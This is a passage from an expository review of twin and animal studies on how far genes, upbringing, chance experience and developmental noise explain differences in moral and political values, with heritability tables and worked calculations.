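The psychologist Bob Altemeyer developed the right-wing authoritarianism scale in 1981. It measures three attitudes that tend to go together: submission to authorities considered legitimate, attachment to social conventions, and hostility toward people who break them. A typical statement is "The real keys to the 'good life' are obedience, discipline, and virtue." The social dominance scale measures support for ranking groups, with one's own group favoured. A typical statement is "If some groups kept to themselves, we would have fewer problems." Someone can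 score high on one scale and low on the other, for instance by wanting strict rules that apply equally to everyone. But the scales overlap, and the 2016 study traced the overlap to aggression against subordinate groups.

The twins rated themselves, and people who knew them rated them too. The researchers then estimated each twin's position from what the two kinds of report had in common. This removes the effect of careless answers, because a twin's slip doesn't affect what a friend reports. It also removes the effect of one rater's habits, such as a tendency to agree with every statement.

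The table gives the corrected correlations. The last two columns apply the bell-curve formulas for political attitudes to them.

| Scale | Twins | Corrected correlation | Average gap, compared with strangers | On opposite sides of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | Identical | 0.88 | 35% | 16% |
| Authoritarianism | Fraternal | 0.60 | 63% | 30% |
| Social dominance | Identical | 0.66 | 58% | 27% |
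| Social dominance | Fraternal | 0.62 | 62% | 29% |

The corrected E is 0.12 for authoritarianism and 0.34 for social dominance. Identical twins raised together end up fairly close in how much they value obedience and convention, but they differ more than half as much as strangers do on whether some groups should rank above others.

An earlier twin study by Riemann and colleagues found a similar effect of the method on personality. Heritability estimates for five broad traits ranged from 0.42 to 0.56 with self-reports alone, and from 0.66 to 0.79 when the researchers added peer reports, which let them separate error from real differences between twins.

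The correction may go too far. If one twin looks down on some group but hides it, friends won't report it, and the combined score will leave out a real difference. Friends who know both twins may also rate them as more alike than they are. Both problems would make E too small, so 0.12 is best read as a low estimate.

On social dominance, fraternal twins were almost as alike as identical twins, so genes can't be the main reason for the likeness. When the researchers accounted for the parents' scores, most of the shared influence was specific to the twins' own generation, as it would be if twins had the same friends. In their 2025 study, Kandler and colleagues added non-twin siblings and found influences on both scales that only twins shared, so two genetically identical children born five years apart would probably differ more than these twins did.

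### Measured experiences explain little

In 1987 Plomin and Denise Daniels asked why children in the same family are so different. They answered that siblings have different experiences, for example when a parent favours one of them or one has a better teacher. Researchers spent the next decade measuring such differences.

*Nonshared environment: a theoretical, methodological, and quantitative review* (Turkheimer and Waldron, 2000) collected 43 studies that compared differences in siblings' experiences with differences in how the siblings turned out. According to Byrnes, the experiences included how parents, teachers and friends treated each child, how the siblings treated each other, and birth order and age gaps. The unshared remainder typically made up half or more of the variance in outcomes, but the measured differences in experience explained a median of less than 2%.

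These studies covered behaviour in general, so they are indirect evidence about values. But if the same held for politics, subtracting 0.02 from a remainder of 0.42 would bring identical twins only about 2 per cent closer together.

Plomin and Daniels considered one possible reason, that the experiences that matter might be "unsystematic, idiosyncratic, or serendipitous events", such as accidents and illnesses. They called this a gloomy prospect because research on such events would probably be fruitless, and they set it aside as too pessimistic. Turkheimer concluded that the gloomy prospect is true and extended it to all experiences, including those that siblings share, such as a divorce that affects each child differently. A child's experiences also depend partly on chance. The average effect of any one experience across many children could then be close to zero, even if it changed every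 child.

On this view, knowing what parents did is little help in predicting which of their children will differ, and in what direction.

A less gloomy reading is that measurement error could hide part of each effect, and that many small effects could add up. Questionnaires about parenting are imperfect, and at a reliability of 0.50 a true effect of 4 per cent would look like 2 per cent. Something similar happened with genes. Turkheimer predicted in 2000 that links between individual genes and complex behaviour would "fail to replicate and accumulate", but Morris (2025), in *Behavioral Genetics and Human Agency*, argues that later studies of whole genomes have proved this prediction wrong. Experiences are harder to study than genes, though. Researchers can identify the same gene variant in a million people from blood samples taken at any age, but they have no record of a single remark that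 changed someone's mind at 14.

### Small causes can still be environmental

Unexplained differences between identical twins raised together are no reason to credit something other than the environment, such as the twins' free choice. Morris argues that these differences have outside causes too, whether or not science ever identifies them. This is an objection to Turkheimer, who, according to Morris, suggested in 2011 that the unexplained differences could measure how much control people have over a trait.

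Small causes of difference can also arise when twins live in the same surroundings. *Noisy information about the environment* (2026) discusses mathematical models in which an animal develops its traits gradually, using imperfect cues about its environment. In these models, individuals with the same genes and the same environment can become strikingly different adults just because they receive different cues by chance.

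An invented example shows how this could work for a moral attitude. Suppose two twins each learn how far to trust strangers from ten encounters, in a town where 70 per cent of encounters go well. Their counts of good encounters will differ by between one and two on average, but one twin could easily have nine and the other five. A researcher who compared their parents, school and neighbourhood would find no difference. If the warier twin then avoids strangers, later experience won't correct the first impression. The random order of a language model's training data is a similar cause of differences.

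### Genetically identical animals

Biologists can test whether the same genes and nearly the same surroundings are enough to determine how an animal behaves. They raise genetically identical animals in closely matched conditions, which nobody can do with human twins. These experiments measure behaviour such as swimming, hiding and exploring, not moral values.

The Amazon molly is a small, all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, raised newborn mollies in identical tanks with the same food and water temperature. A third were separated from birth by sponge walls that let water through but blocked sight and contact. The others spent their first 7 or 28 days with their sisters. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each one in a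 round arena and measured how far it swam in five minutes. They tested 94 fish, four times each.

Lasting differences between fish accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in distance swum, even among those that had lived apart from birth. Biologists call this percentage repeatability. Most of the rest came from individual fish swimming farther on some days than on others, which a twin study would count as measurement error. The clones varied about as much as non-clonal fish of a related species had in similar tests. Time spent with sisters made no significant difference, so the fish had not simply pushed one another into different roles.

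For *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 isolated clonal mollies every three seconds during daylight for ten weeks to find out when the differences begin. On the first day of life, the repeatability of swimming speed from hour to hour was already 0.65. The differences then widened, and a fish's speed in its first week predicted its speed in its tenth. The clones had therefore become different either before birth or within their first few hours.

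A larger experiment suggests that some of this came from the mothers. *Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026) tracked 107 mollies for their first four weeks. The mother's identity explained 66 per cent of the variance in swimming speed, while lasting differences between individual fish explained only 6 per cent. For time spent near a refuge, the mother's identity explained 2 per cent and individual differences explained 27 per cent. The mothers' own behaviour did not predict their daughters', so the mothers may have passed on something like hormones or nutrients. The 2022 study found no effect of mothers, but it had only eight mothers, compared with 13 in the later study.

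In a twin study, whatever a mother passes on equally to all her young would count as shared environment. Only the 6 and 27 per cent correspond to the variation left after genes and shared environment are accounted for. The evidence from swimming speed is therefore weaker than it looked in 2022, but hiding still varied a good deal among sisters with the same genes and the same mother.

Gallagher and colleagues also kept some of the fish in water that contained chemical traces of a predator. On average, those fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to the refuge, but the lasting differences among them were as large as those among the other fish.

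Mice in richer surroundings give a similar result. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* annotates a 2013 study in which Freund and colleagues kept 40 inbred female mice together for three months in a large, multi-level enclosure. Radio tags and 20 antennas recorded where each mouse went. The researchers scored how evenly each mouse spread its time over the enclosure and kept a running total over four 24-day periods. By the end, the variance of these totals across mice was 22 times what it had been after the first period.

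Much of that increase comes from using cumulative totals. If each mouse's habits had never changed, the difference between any two mice's totals would still have grown fourfold, and the variance 16-fold. The mice did become more different from one another, but by much less than 22-fold.

Mice that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons. *Association between exploratory activity and social individuality in genetically identical mice* (Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues, 2015) reports both roaming and social behaviour in a parallel enclosure. Midway through the experiment, mice that roamed more widely approached and sniffed other mice less often (a correlation of −0.49), but the correlation had almost disappeared by the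 last round of observations (−0.11).

### Randomness in development

Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, thinks much of the variation can be explained without differences in the surroundings. Even the most careful animal experiment may contain such differences unnoticed, such as slightly warmer water in one corner of a tank. In Quanta Magazine's *Nature Versus Nurture?* (2020), he argues that a genome encodes biochemical rules by which an embryo organises itself, rather than a blueprint. Those rules work through molecules that collide and bind at random, so cells with the same genes make different amounts of a protein, and nerve fibres form different connections. A chance event in an early embryo can have large effects later, because one cell may have millions of descendants.

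The best evidence that differences can arise without different genes or surroundings comes from comparing parts of a single organism. In 2002 Michael Elowitz and colleagues gave bacteria two fluorescent genes, one cyan and one yellow, that were regulated in the same way. The two genes shared a cell, and so had the same surroundings, yet the cell produced the two colours in unequal amounts. In fruit flies, Bassem Hassan's team found that certain neurons connect differently on the left and right sides of the brain, although both sides have the same genes. A difference in upbringing seems unlikely to explain this, because both sides belong to the same fly.

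Hassan's team then found that flies with more lopsided wiring walked more directly toward a target. Altering a gene to make the wiring more symmetrical made the flies wander more, and making it less symmetrical made them walk straighter. Random differences in these neurons explained 35 to 40 per cent of the variation in how the flies walked. The share was lower in nine-banded armadillos, which always give birth to identical quadruplets. A study of five litters attributed about 10 per cent of the total variation among the animals to developmental noise, though it looked mainly at gene activity in the blood.

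Mitchell (2022) applies the argument to people in *Developmental noise is an overlooked contributor to innate variation in psychological traits*. If he is right, "innate" and "genetic" don't mean the same thing, and identical twins can be born with different temperaments. They might react differently to the same parents from the start, and some differences that seem to come from different experiences would have begun in the womb.

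Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that noise could explain as much as half the variation in some human traits. The limit is lower for political attitudes in the twin data. Noise that makes identical twins differ is part of E, so it can't explain more than E does. If the corrected German correlations are right, E accounts for 12 per cent of the real differences in authoritarianism and 34 per cent of those in social dominance, and some of that must come from the twins' separate experiences.

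## Twin studies of moral judgement and personal values

Most of the twin evidence on politics comes from questions about policies and social groups. But people can support the same policy for different moral reasons, or share the same moral concerns and disagree about a policy because they expect different results from it. Some researchers have therefore asked twins about morality more directly, by posing dilemmas and by asking which considerations bear on right and wrong and what matters most in the twins' own lives. Their estimates differ widely, partly because they asked different questions.

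### Moral foundations theory

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory to explain why cultures differ in what they consider immoral. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong largely by intuition, and their intuitions rest on five evolved concerns, called foundations:

- **Care:** not harming others.
- **Fairness:** treating people justly and returning what one owes.
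- **Loyalty:** standing by one's family, group or country.
- **Authority:** respecting leaders, laws and duties.
- **Sanctity:** keeping body and mind pure, often by religious standards.

Researchers call care and fairness the individualising foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations, because they hold groups together.

Not everyone accepts moral foundations theory's count of five foundations. *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico) models each foundation as a change to the payoffs in a simple two-player game. All five could survive natural selection in this model, but a smaller set would have the same effect. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) found that existing models of the theory's questionnaire fit people's answers poorly.

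That questionnaire has two kinds of item. In "relevance" items, respondents say how much a consideration, such as whether someone was harmed, matters when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In "judgement" items, they say whether they agree with moral statements. The standard version has 30 items, six for each foundation, and a shorter version has 20.

### The dispute over heritability

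*Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017) used Australian twins to test three predictions that Kevin Smith and colleagues drew from moral foundations theory: people's foundations should stay fairly stable, genes should account for some of the differences between people, and a change in someone's foundations should lead to a change in their politics. The twins answered questions about their foundations around 2008 and again about 18 months later. Their scores changed substantially, but the changes did little to explain changes in their political attitudes, and the team found little evidence that the foundations were heritable. Smith, a political scientist, had set out to confirm the theory, and he describes the team poring over the data in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals' role in political ideology*.

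Haidt reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal in 2014 and published his review when the study came out. In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, he points out that the first wave used only ten items, two per foundation, all of them relevance items. To see how much this mattered, he took the answers of 28,596 people who had completed the original 40-item questionnaire and scored them in three ways. The last column ignores whether a foundation goes with liberal or conservative views.

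| Version | Items per foundation | Average reliability | Average correlation with political ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Short | 4 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| First wave of the twin study | 2 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

Haidt compares the study to tracking two mountains over two years, one from a child's drawings and the other from photographs. The mountain in the drawings would seem to have changed a lot. The photographs correspond to the study's 23-item measure of the twins' political ideology.

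With his reliability figures of 0.53 for the first wave and 0.71 for the second, the two sets of scores would correlate at only √(0.53 × 0.71) = 0.61 even if nobody's foundations changed between the waves. Low reliability also lowers estimates of heritability. A true genetic share (A) of 0.40 would show up as 0.21 in the first wave, so identical twins would correlate only about 0.11 more highly than fraternal twins. In a study with 300 pairs of each kind, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.08, so the study could easily miss it.

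Low reliability alone should have reduced the average correlation with ideology from 0.45 to about 0.38, but the correlation fell to 0.29. The ten items therefore seem to measure something slightly different from the full questionnaire. This fits Haidt's complaint that three of them were among the worst of the original 40, and that relevance items capture people's theories about their own judgements better than the judgements themselves.

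Relevance items also reflect people's answering habits. The 20 relevance items had a joint reliability of 0.85, against 0.73 for the 20 judgement items, and the gap was wider in a representative American sample. Answers about all five foundations shouldn't agree closely, because someone who cares about loyalty need not care about fairness. Haidt concluded that some people rate everything as highly relevant.

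Smith and colleagues had defended their measure by showing that its two-item scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with scores from four items. But the four items included the two, so some correlation was guaranteed. Haidt generated columns of random digits, averaged two of them, and compared the result with the average of all four. The correlation was 0.74. (In theory it should be √(2/4), or 0.71.)

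*Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (Smith and Hatemi, 2020), a reply by two of the team, reanalysed the questionnaire data in ways meant to raise the heritability estimate, such as dropping every item on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. The genetic share was still at most 0.14 with ten items and 0.24 with 20, and models without any genetic influence fitted just as well.

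Haidt's objection invalidates the stability result, which depends on comparing the second wave with a badly measured first one. The heritability result is harder to dismiss, because the second wave used the 20-item version, which Haidt accepts as a minimum. Even if that version's reliability was only 0.71, correcting for it would raise the 0.24 estimate to just 0.34, and the researchers had already deliberately inflated the 0.24. Genes could still matter a good deal for moral concerns, but this sample provides little evidence that they do.

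### Larger estimates from other twins

Zakharin and Bates (2022) reached a different conclusion from two twin studies with 2,020 people in total. They analysed what the foundations have in common as well as each one separately. Their model estimates a broad factor from the overlap between several scales, then divides its variance into genetic and environmental shares. The factor excludes errors that affect only one scale, so the estimates should be higher than those from raw scores.

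The genetic share was 0.49 for the individualising factor and 0.66 for the binding factor, which leaves at most 0.51 and 0.34 for the unshared remainder (E). Identical twins raised together would be no more than 71 per cent as far apart as strangers in their concern for individuals and 58 per cent in their concern for the group. Care, fairness and sanctity also had their own genetic influences. The researchers suggest that the distinction between loyalty and authority might be purely learned, or that their abbreviated questionnaires might have been too crude to detect a genetic difference.

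A third factor, a general tendency to find everything morally important, had a genetic share of 0.40. It could reflect real moral seriousness or a habit of giving high ratings. A twin study of another questionnaire, which covers seven kinds of morality including family, heroism, deference and property rights, gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers again needed a general factor to fit the answers, but it was not significantly heritable, and they thought it might reflect response bias (Health & Medicine Week, 2024). The specific kinds of morality did show genetic influence.

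Among 546 German twins (102 identical and 171 fraternal pairs), the results for the binding foundations were almost the reverse. This analysis also corrected for measurement error. Dashes in the table mark minor shares, and the last column is calculated from E using the bell-curve formula for political attitudes.

| Foundation | Genetic share (A) | Shared environment (C) | Unshared remainder (E) | Average gap between identical twins, compared with strangers |
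|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.76 | – | 0.21 | 46% |
| Fairness | 0.44 | – | 0.50 | 71% |
| Loyalty | – | 0.26 | 0.62 | 79% |
| Authority | – | 0.33 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Sanctity | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 67% |

On these figures, identical twins have similar views on harming people but differ almost as much as strangers on authority. A shared upbringing clearly matters here only for the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Most of its influence acted on all three together, as one would expect if some families are more traditional or religious than others.

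The sample is too small to settle whether binding concerns are heritable. A is twice the difference between two correlations, so the error in that difference doubles too. With this many pairs, the standard error of A for authority is at least 0.2, so the German data can't exclude a genetic share of 0.40. The estimate of E is more secure because it uses only identical twins. Treated as an ordinary correlation from 102 pairs, their correlation of 0.33 on authority would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.49, while the interval for care would be 0.70 to 0.85. The difference between care and authority is therefore probably real in this sample, though its causes remain uncertain.

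### Dilemmas and utilitarian principles

According to dual process theory, associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, quick emotional reactions compete with slower reasoning in moral judgement. Researchers in this tradition use dilemmas like the trolley case, in which people's emotional reaction is to recoil from doing harm, while reasoning tends to favour saving the larger number.

Smith and Hatemi gave twins such dilemmas and found consistent, statistically significant heritability, although members of the same team had found little with the foundations questionnaire. One explanation is that a dilemma prompts a moral reaction, while a relevance item asks people to describe how they usually think, and they may not know how they do. The questionnaire could then miss a heritable disposition that the dilemmas detect.

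But someone can be willing to sacrifice one person for five without being concerned for everyone's welfare. They might push a stranger in front of a train because they mind killing less than most people do. Kahane, Everett and colleagues built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two traits separately. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most overall well-being. Five of the scale's nine statements measure impartial beneficence. One of them is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it could greatly help others. The other four measure acceptance of instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. Scores on the two parts are largely independent. People with more empathy tend to score higher on beneficence and lower on harm.

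In *Genetic origins of Utilitarian versus Kantian moral philosophy*, Timothy Bates gave this scale to twins from a long-running study in Brisbane. (Kantian ethics holds that some duties apply whatever the consequences.) The sample included 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins, according to *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025). Genetic differences accounted for 58 per cent of the variance in beneficence, 42 per cent in harm and 52 per cent in the total score. The genetic influences on the two parts hardly overlapped, and growing up in the same home made little difference to the twins' scores.

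If the home's effect is close to zero, the unshared remainder is about 0.42 for beneficence and 0.58 for harm. Identical twins would then be 65 per cent as far apart as strangers on how much they think people owe others in general, and 76 per cent as far apart on whether harming the innocent can be justified. Some of that difference is measurement error, particularly for harm, which has only four items. As on the conservatism scale, twins with equal totals can also hold different views. For instance, one twin might want to give away most of her income and refuse to harm anyone, while her sister accepts torture and gives nothing.

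Parents and young children don't agree much about dilemmas either. *Early ethics* compared preschool children's answers to five dilemmas with their mothers'. Mothers and their own children gave the same answer 56 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for randomly matched pairs. The design can't show whether the extra agreement comes from genes or the home. Most of the children were hospital outpatients with a chronic disease, so the figures might differ for other families.

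### Schwartz's basic values

The foundations questionnaire and the dilemmas are about what is right, whereas Schwartz's theory is about what people consider important, which includes pleasure and success as well as morality. The theory arranges the ten basic values in a circle. People who rate one value highly tend to rate neighbouring values highly too, as with conformity and security. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict, such as conformity and self-direction, so people who rate one highly tend to rate the other low.

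Two dimensions summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (conformity, tradition and security). The other runs from self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) to self-enhancement (power and achievement).

*Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, by Knafo and Spinath, was the first twin study of children's values and covered 271 German pairs aged 7 to 11. *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, a larger German study by Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), covered 399 pairs of the same ages and most of their parents. The children read short portraits, such as one of someone who likes to take risks and is always looking for adventures, and rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled each person. The researchers left out tradition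 and universalism to keep the questionnaire short.

They then subtracted each child's average rating from that child's score on each value. A child who gives benevolence a 6 and everything else a 5 ends up with the same adjusted scores as one who gives benevolence a 4 and everything else a 3. This removes the effect of rating everything highly, which was a problem with the foundations questionnaire. The researchers also adjusted for sex. Girls value benevolence more than boys do on average, so without the adjustment opposite-sex fraternal twins would look less alike for a reason unrelated to sharing only half their genes.

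The shares in the table are corrected for unreliability. "Shared influences" combines the parents' influence, other surroundings that twins share, and the link between the parents' genes and the home they provide.

| Value | Genetic share | Shared influences | Unshared remainder | Average gap between identical twins, compared with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 56% |
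| Achievement | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Benevolence | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 64% |
| Power | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 64% |
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 69% |
| Stimulation | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 73% |
| Hedonism | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Security | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 88% |

The estimates for individual values are unreliable. On achievement, identical twins correlated at 0.49, same-sex fraternal twins at 0.04, and opposite-sex fraternal twins at 0.20. Same-sex fraternal twins should not be less alike than opposite-sex ones, so at least one of these correlations must be off by chance. Averaged over the eight values, the genetic share was 0.37 and the unshared remainder was 0.50.

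Because the parents filled in the questionnaire too, Kandler and colleagues could estimate their influence directly. If the mother's and father's values are unrelated, the correlation between mother and child is:

r(mother, child) = A/2 + m

Here A is the additive genetic share and m is the mother's direct influence. For benevolence, A was 0.18 and m was 0.10, so the model predicts a correlation of 0.19. The rest of the genetic share in the table comes partly from gene combinations, which parents don't pass on intact, and partly from the correction for unreliability. An influence of 0.10 adds only 0.01 (0.10²) to the variance that siblings share, and even that influence was statistically uncertain. Averaged over all eight values, the parents' direct influence explained about 1 per cent of the differences between children.

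Partner choice can't explain this result, because it raises the estimate of shared influence. It also matters less here than in politics, since spouses' values correlated at only 0.02 to 0.25, compared with 0.62 or more for ideology. The children's age is a more serious concern, because parents might have more influence on values that children form later. With 399 pairs, the study could also have missed small effects.

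The fractions don't show how much the children agreed. On average they rated benevolence 2.4 points above power on the six-point scale, and their parents also put benevolence first and power last. Parents may well have taught nearly all these children that kindness matters more than being in charge, but teaching common to all homes wouldn't count toward the shared environment. Twins who differ in how much they value power mostly still rate it below benevolence.

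Other studies also find genetic influence on values, but not always on the same ones. *Values in Middle Childhood* (Uzefovsky and colleagues, 2016) examined seven-year-old Israeli twins. Genetic differences explained 29 per cent of the variance in self-transcendence, 47 per cent in self-enhancement and 31 per cent in conservation, but none in openness to change. In the German children, self-direction, which is part of openness to change, was among the most heritable values.

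*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most of them, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. Shared environment generally mattered less than genes, and every value showed some variation that neither explained. The range makes values look more heritable than they are because it leaves out estimates too low to be significant, such as the estimate of zero for security in Germany.

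### How the choice of questions affects the measured spread

Twin correlations can differ widely between measures with similar names. After correction for measurement error, German identical twins correlated at 0.88 on right-wing authoritarianism but at only 0.33 on the authority foundation, although both concern respect for authority. Part of the gap may come from the samples and from the friends' reports used in the first figure. But the authoritarianism scale also covers convention and hostility toward rule-breakers, so it reflects a person's politics and religion as well as their view of authority.

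In *Basic value orientations and moral foundations*, Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) used 555 pairs of twins to test how far two of these instruments agree. They expected conservation values to match the binding foundations and self-transcendence to match the individualising ones. Conservation and the binding foundations overlapped and shared many genetic influences, but each also had genetic influences of its own. Self-transcendence and the individualising foundations were separate traits with a genetic link. A person can therefore rank other people's welfare high among their own goals without treating harm and fairness as the main tests of right and wrong.

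Abstract questions probably understate some disagreements. Two sisters may both call fairness highly relevant but disagree about whether a tax is fair. Questions about policy can overstate differences in values, since the sisters may want the same outcome and disagree only about whether the tax would bring it about. Finding that twins are close on principles and far apart on policies would therefore not necessarily show that their values differ.

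Unstable answers can make people with the same attitude appear to differ. Suppose two sisters would each agree to sacrifice one person in a dilemma 70 per cent of the time. If each is asked once, they will give different answers 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.70 × 0.30). If one sister's figure were 70 per cent and the other's 30, they would differ 58 per cent of the time. A single dilemma can therefore hardly distinguish sisters who share an attitude from sisters with opposite ones. Over 20 similar dilemmas, sisters with the same attitude would each agree to about 14 sacrifices, while sisters with opposite attitudes would agree to about 14 and 6.

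To remove the effect of moods, researchers need to ask the same people again after a week or two, before their values have had much time to change. Asking more questions on the same day doesn't remove it. If a twin's answers differ from her own earlier ones as often as they differ from her sister's, the study has found no difference between the twins' values.

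## How values change between adolescence and old age

Children live under their parents' rules for about 18 years and then live perhaps 60 more years without those rules. Researchers can't tell from one survey of twins at a single age whether the effects of upbringing on their values last, so they compare twins of different ages or question the same people again years later.

### Before and after leaving home

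In *Age Changes in the Causes of Individual Differences in Conservatism* (1997), Eaves and colleagues compared age groups using 3,416 identical and 3,780 fraternal twin pairs, aged from 9 to over 75. Kornadt, Hufer and colleagues report in *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* (2018) that the environment twins shared accounted for much of the variation in conservatism up to the age of 20, while genes mattered most in adults.

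In a later study, *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (2009), Hatemi, Funk and colleagues followed twins through childhood and adolescence and compared them with adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before young adulthood. The influence of the shared home grew markedly between ages 9 and 17. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home, and it stayed about the same for the rest of adult life.

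Kornadt and colleagues cite an adoption study by Abrahamson and colleagues, which also found that the shared home strongly influenced religiousness and conservatism in adolescents aged 12 to 15, while genes had less influence.

If the influence of a home fades in this way, children with different genes lose most of the likeness it gave them, while identical twins may stay just as close. In an invented example, the genetic share (A) rises from 0.10 at age 16 to 0.45 at 30, the shared environment (C) falls from 0.50 to 0.15, and the unshared remainder (E) stays at 0.40. Unrelated children from one home would be 71 per cent as far apart as strangers at 16 and 92 per cent at 30. Identical twins would stay at 63 per cent, because E hasn't changed.

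These results could be explained in other ways. Someone who was 70 in the 1990s grew up in a very different world from someone who was 15, so comparing ages also means comparing generations. Teenagers who disagree with their parents may leave home sooner, in which case leaving would be partly a result of their attitudes. A nine-year-old with no opinion about capitalism may repeat what she heard at dinner, which would add to C even though she never held the view.

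### German twins at 15, 21 and 27

Kandler and colleagues expected to find the same shift in their 2025 study of authoritarianism and social dominance. They used TwinLife, a representative study of German twin families. The twins were on average 15, 21 and 27 years old, and their parents and some non-twin siblings answered the same questions.

The researchers registered in advance their predictions that genetic variance would rise with age and that passive gene–environment correlation would decline as children became independent. Passive gene–environment correlation is the correlation between the genes parents pass on and the home they provide.

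Neither prediction held, because a model that let the genetic variance and the passive correlation differ between age groups fitted the data no better than one that held them equal (p = 0.37 for authoritarianism and 0.67 for social dominance). The influence of surroundings that only twins share did grow. For authoritarianism, it was negligible at 15 but statistically significant in the adult twins, and twins resembled each other most at 27, when most people no longer live with their parents.

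The researchers suggest that twins talk more about politics with each other and with mutual friends once they are old enough to vote. Belonging to the same generation can't be the whole explanation, because the twins' other siblings were of a similar age on average and didn't show the effect. It's also unlikely that 15-year-olds simply answered more carelessly, since the increase remained after correction for measurement error.

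With the three age groups combined and measurement error removed, E was 0.14 for authoritarianism and 0.37 for social dominance. Identical twins would then be 37 per cent as far apart as strangers in authoritarianism and 61 per cent as far apart in social dominance. The 2016 study that removed error differently, by adding friends' reports, gave nearly the same distances of 35 and 58 per cent. Passive gene–environment correlation accounted for about 17 per cent of the variance in authoritarianism, and parents also influenced their children's authoritarianism directly. Neither effect was significant for social dominance.

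These estimates depend heavily on the correction, because each scale had only four questions. The social dominance scale had a reliability of only 0.50, even lower than that of the authoritarianism scale. The oldest group had only 281 complete pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that a larger study might detect age differences that theirs missed. TwinLife measured the two attitudes only once, between 2018 and 2020, so the 27-year-olds may differ from the 15-year-olds because of when they grew up.

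The results may disagree with those of the older studies because the studies measured different traits. Kornadt and colleagues had studied two of the same TwinLife birth cohorts a few years earlier, at ages 17 and 23. Genetic influences on political participation and interest were mostly larger at 23, and shared environment mattered at 17. Kandler and colleagues also cite a study by Hufer and colleagues in which genetic influence on left–right orientation was greater in young adults than in adolescents. Genes may therefore come to matter more for how interested people are in politics, or for which side they take, without mattering more for how much they value obedience.

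### Whether twins change together

Comparisons between age groups can't show who changed. For that, researchers have to question the same twins repeatedly.

*Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues, 2024) used three surveys of 2,471 Danish twins. The twins were born between 1970 and 1989 and answered in 2009, 2012 and 2019 (Dolan, 2024, *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology*). The surveys measured social ideology with questions on crime, homosexuality and national customs, and economic ideology with questions on taxes, income inequality and social reforms.

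The researchers used a growth model, which gives each person a starting level and a rate of change. They could then apply the twin model to both.

Genes and environment both contributed to the stability of the twins' views, but only the environment explained the changes. Changes in social ideology came only from the shared environment, while changes in economic ideology came from both shared and unshared experiences. A trend that moved all Danes equally would not appear in these results, so something must have moved both twins in a pair together, and some pairs further than others.

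That is surprising in people who were already between about 20 and 39 at the first survey. Their upbringing was over, but they may still have shared friends, relatives and a home town. If both twins in a Danish pair changed for the same reasons, their views on homosexuality could have shifted a lot without becoming more different from each other.

Results from Minnesota were different. In *Authoritarianism as a personality trait*, Ludeke and Krueger (2013) measured authoritarianism in twins born between 1947 and 1955, first in the early 1990s and again about 15 years later. Of these twins, 540 answered both surveys. The genetic and shared influences were almost the same at both times (correlations of 1.00 and 0.93). Most of the change came from unshared experience.

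The twins in Ludeke and Krueger's study are good evidence that upbringing can have a lasting effect. The shared environment explained 22% of the variation in authoritarianism when the twins were about 40 and 19% when they were in their fifties, though the second estimate has a confidence interval from 0% to 39%. These estimates allow for partner choice. The shared environment also explained about a quarter of the stability in authoritarianism over the 15 years, and genes explained more than half.

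The identical twins hardly moved apart in middle age. The correlation between their scores fell from 0.67 at the first survey to 0.59 at the second, but mostly because the second questionnaire was shorter and less reliable. Dividing each correlation by its questionnaire's reliability (0.94 and 0.87) gives 0.71 and 0.68.

The direction of their differences was less stable. The difference between two identical twins comes entirely from E, and its values at the two surveys correlated at only 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the more authoritarian twin at 40 was still the more authoritarian one 15 years later in about 62 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Allowing for measurement error raises the 62 per cent to about two-thirds. Much of what separates identical twins at one time is therefore temporary, but other differences of about the same size replace it.

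A person's later score correlated at 0.74 with their own 1990s score and almost as strongly, at 0.63, with their identical twin's 1990s score.

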